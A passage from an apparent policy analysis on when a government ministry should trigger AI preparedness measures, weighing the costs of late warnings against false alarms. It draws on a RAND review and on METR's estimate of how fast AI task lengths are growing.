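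Late warnings do more damage to this plan. If preparing after the alarm saved only half as much as preparing now, the expected cost would be £3.3 billion. If it saved less than about a third as much, the ministry would do better to drop the trigger and wait. A false alarm that led to restrictions would cost £3 billion or £6 billion, so the ministry should require stronger evidence before restricting than before preparing.

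The harm from false alarms is harder to measure than the invented costs suggest. The RAND review notes that regulation can favour large firms over small ones and discourage research that nobody will ever know about, whereas a failure to prepare is easy to see and to blame on someone. Officials who count only the visible harm will set their triggers too low.

The speed of AI progress may be the biggest problem. Suppose a ministry needs 18 months to pass a law, hire staff and test its systems, and wants to be ready when AI can complete month-long software projects (about 167 working hours). If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold while the ministry prepares. The ministry would therefore have to start when AI can complete tasks of about seven hours, a level that METR's estimate had already passed by February 2026. Jobs policies face the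 same problem. The RAND review would base them on observed effects, but it warns that unemployment insurance and retraining take years to set up, so governments would have to build them before the effects appear.
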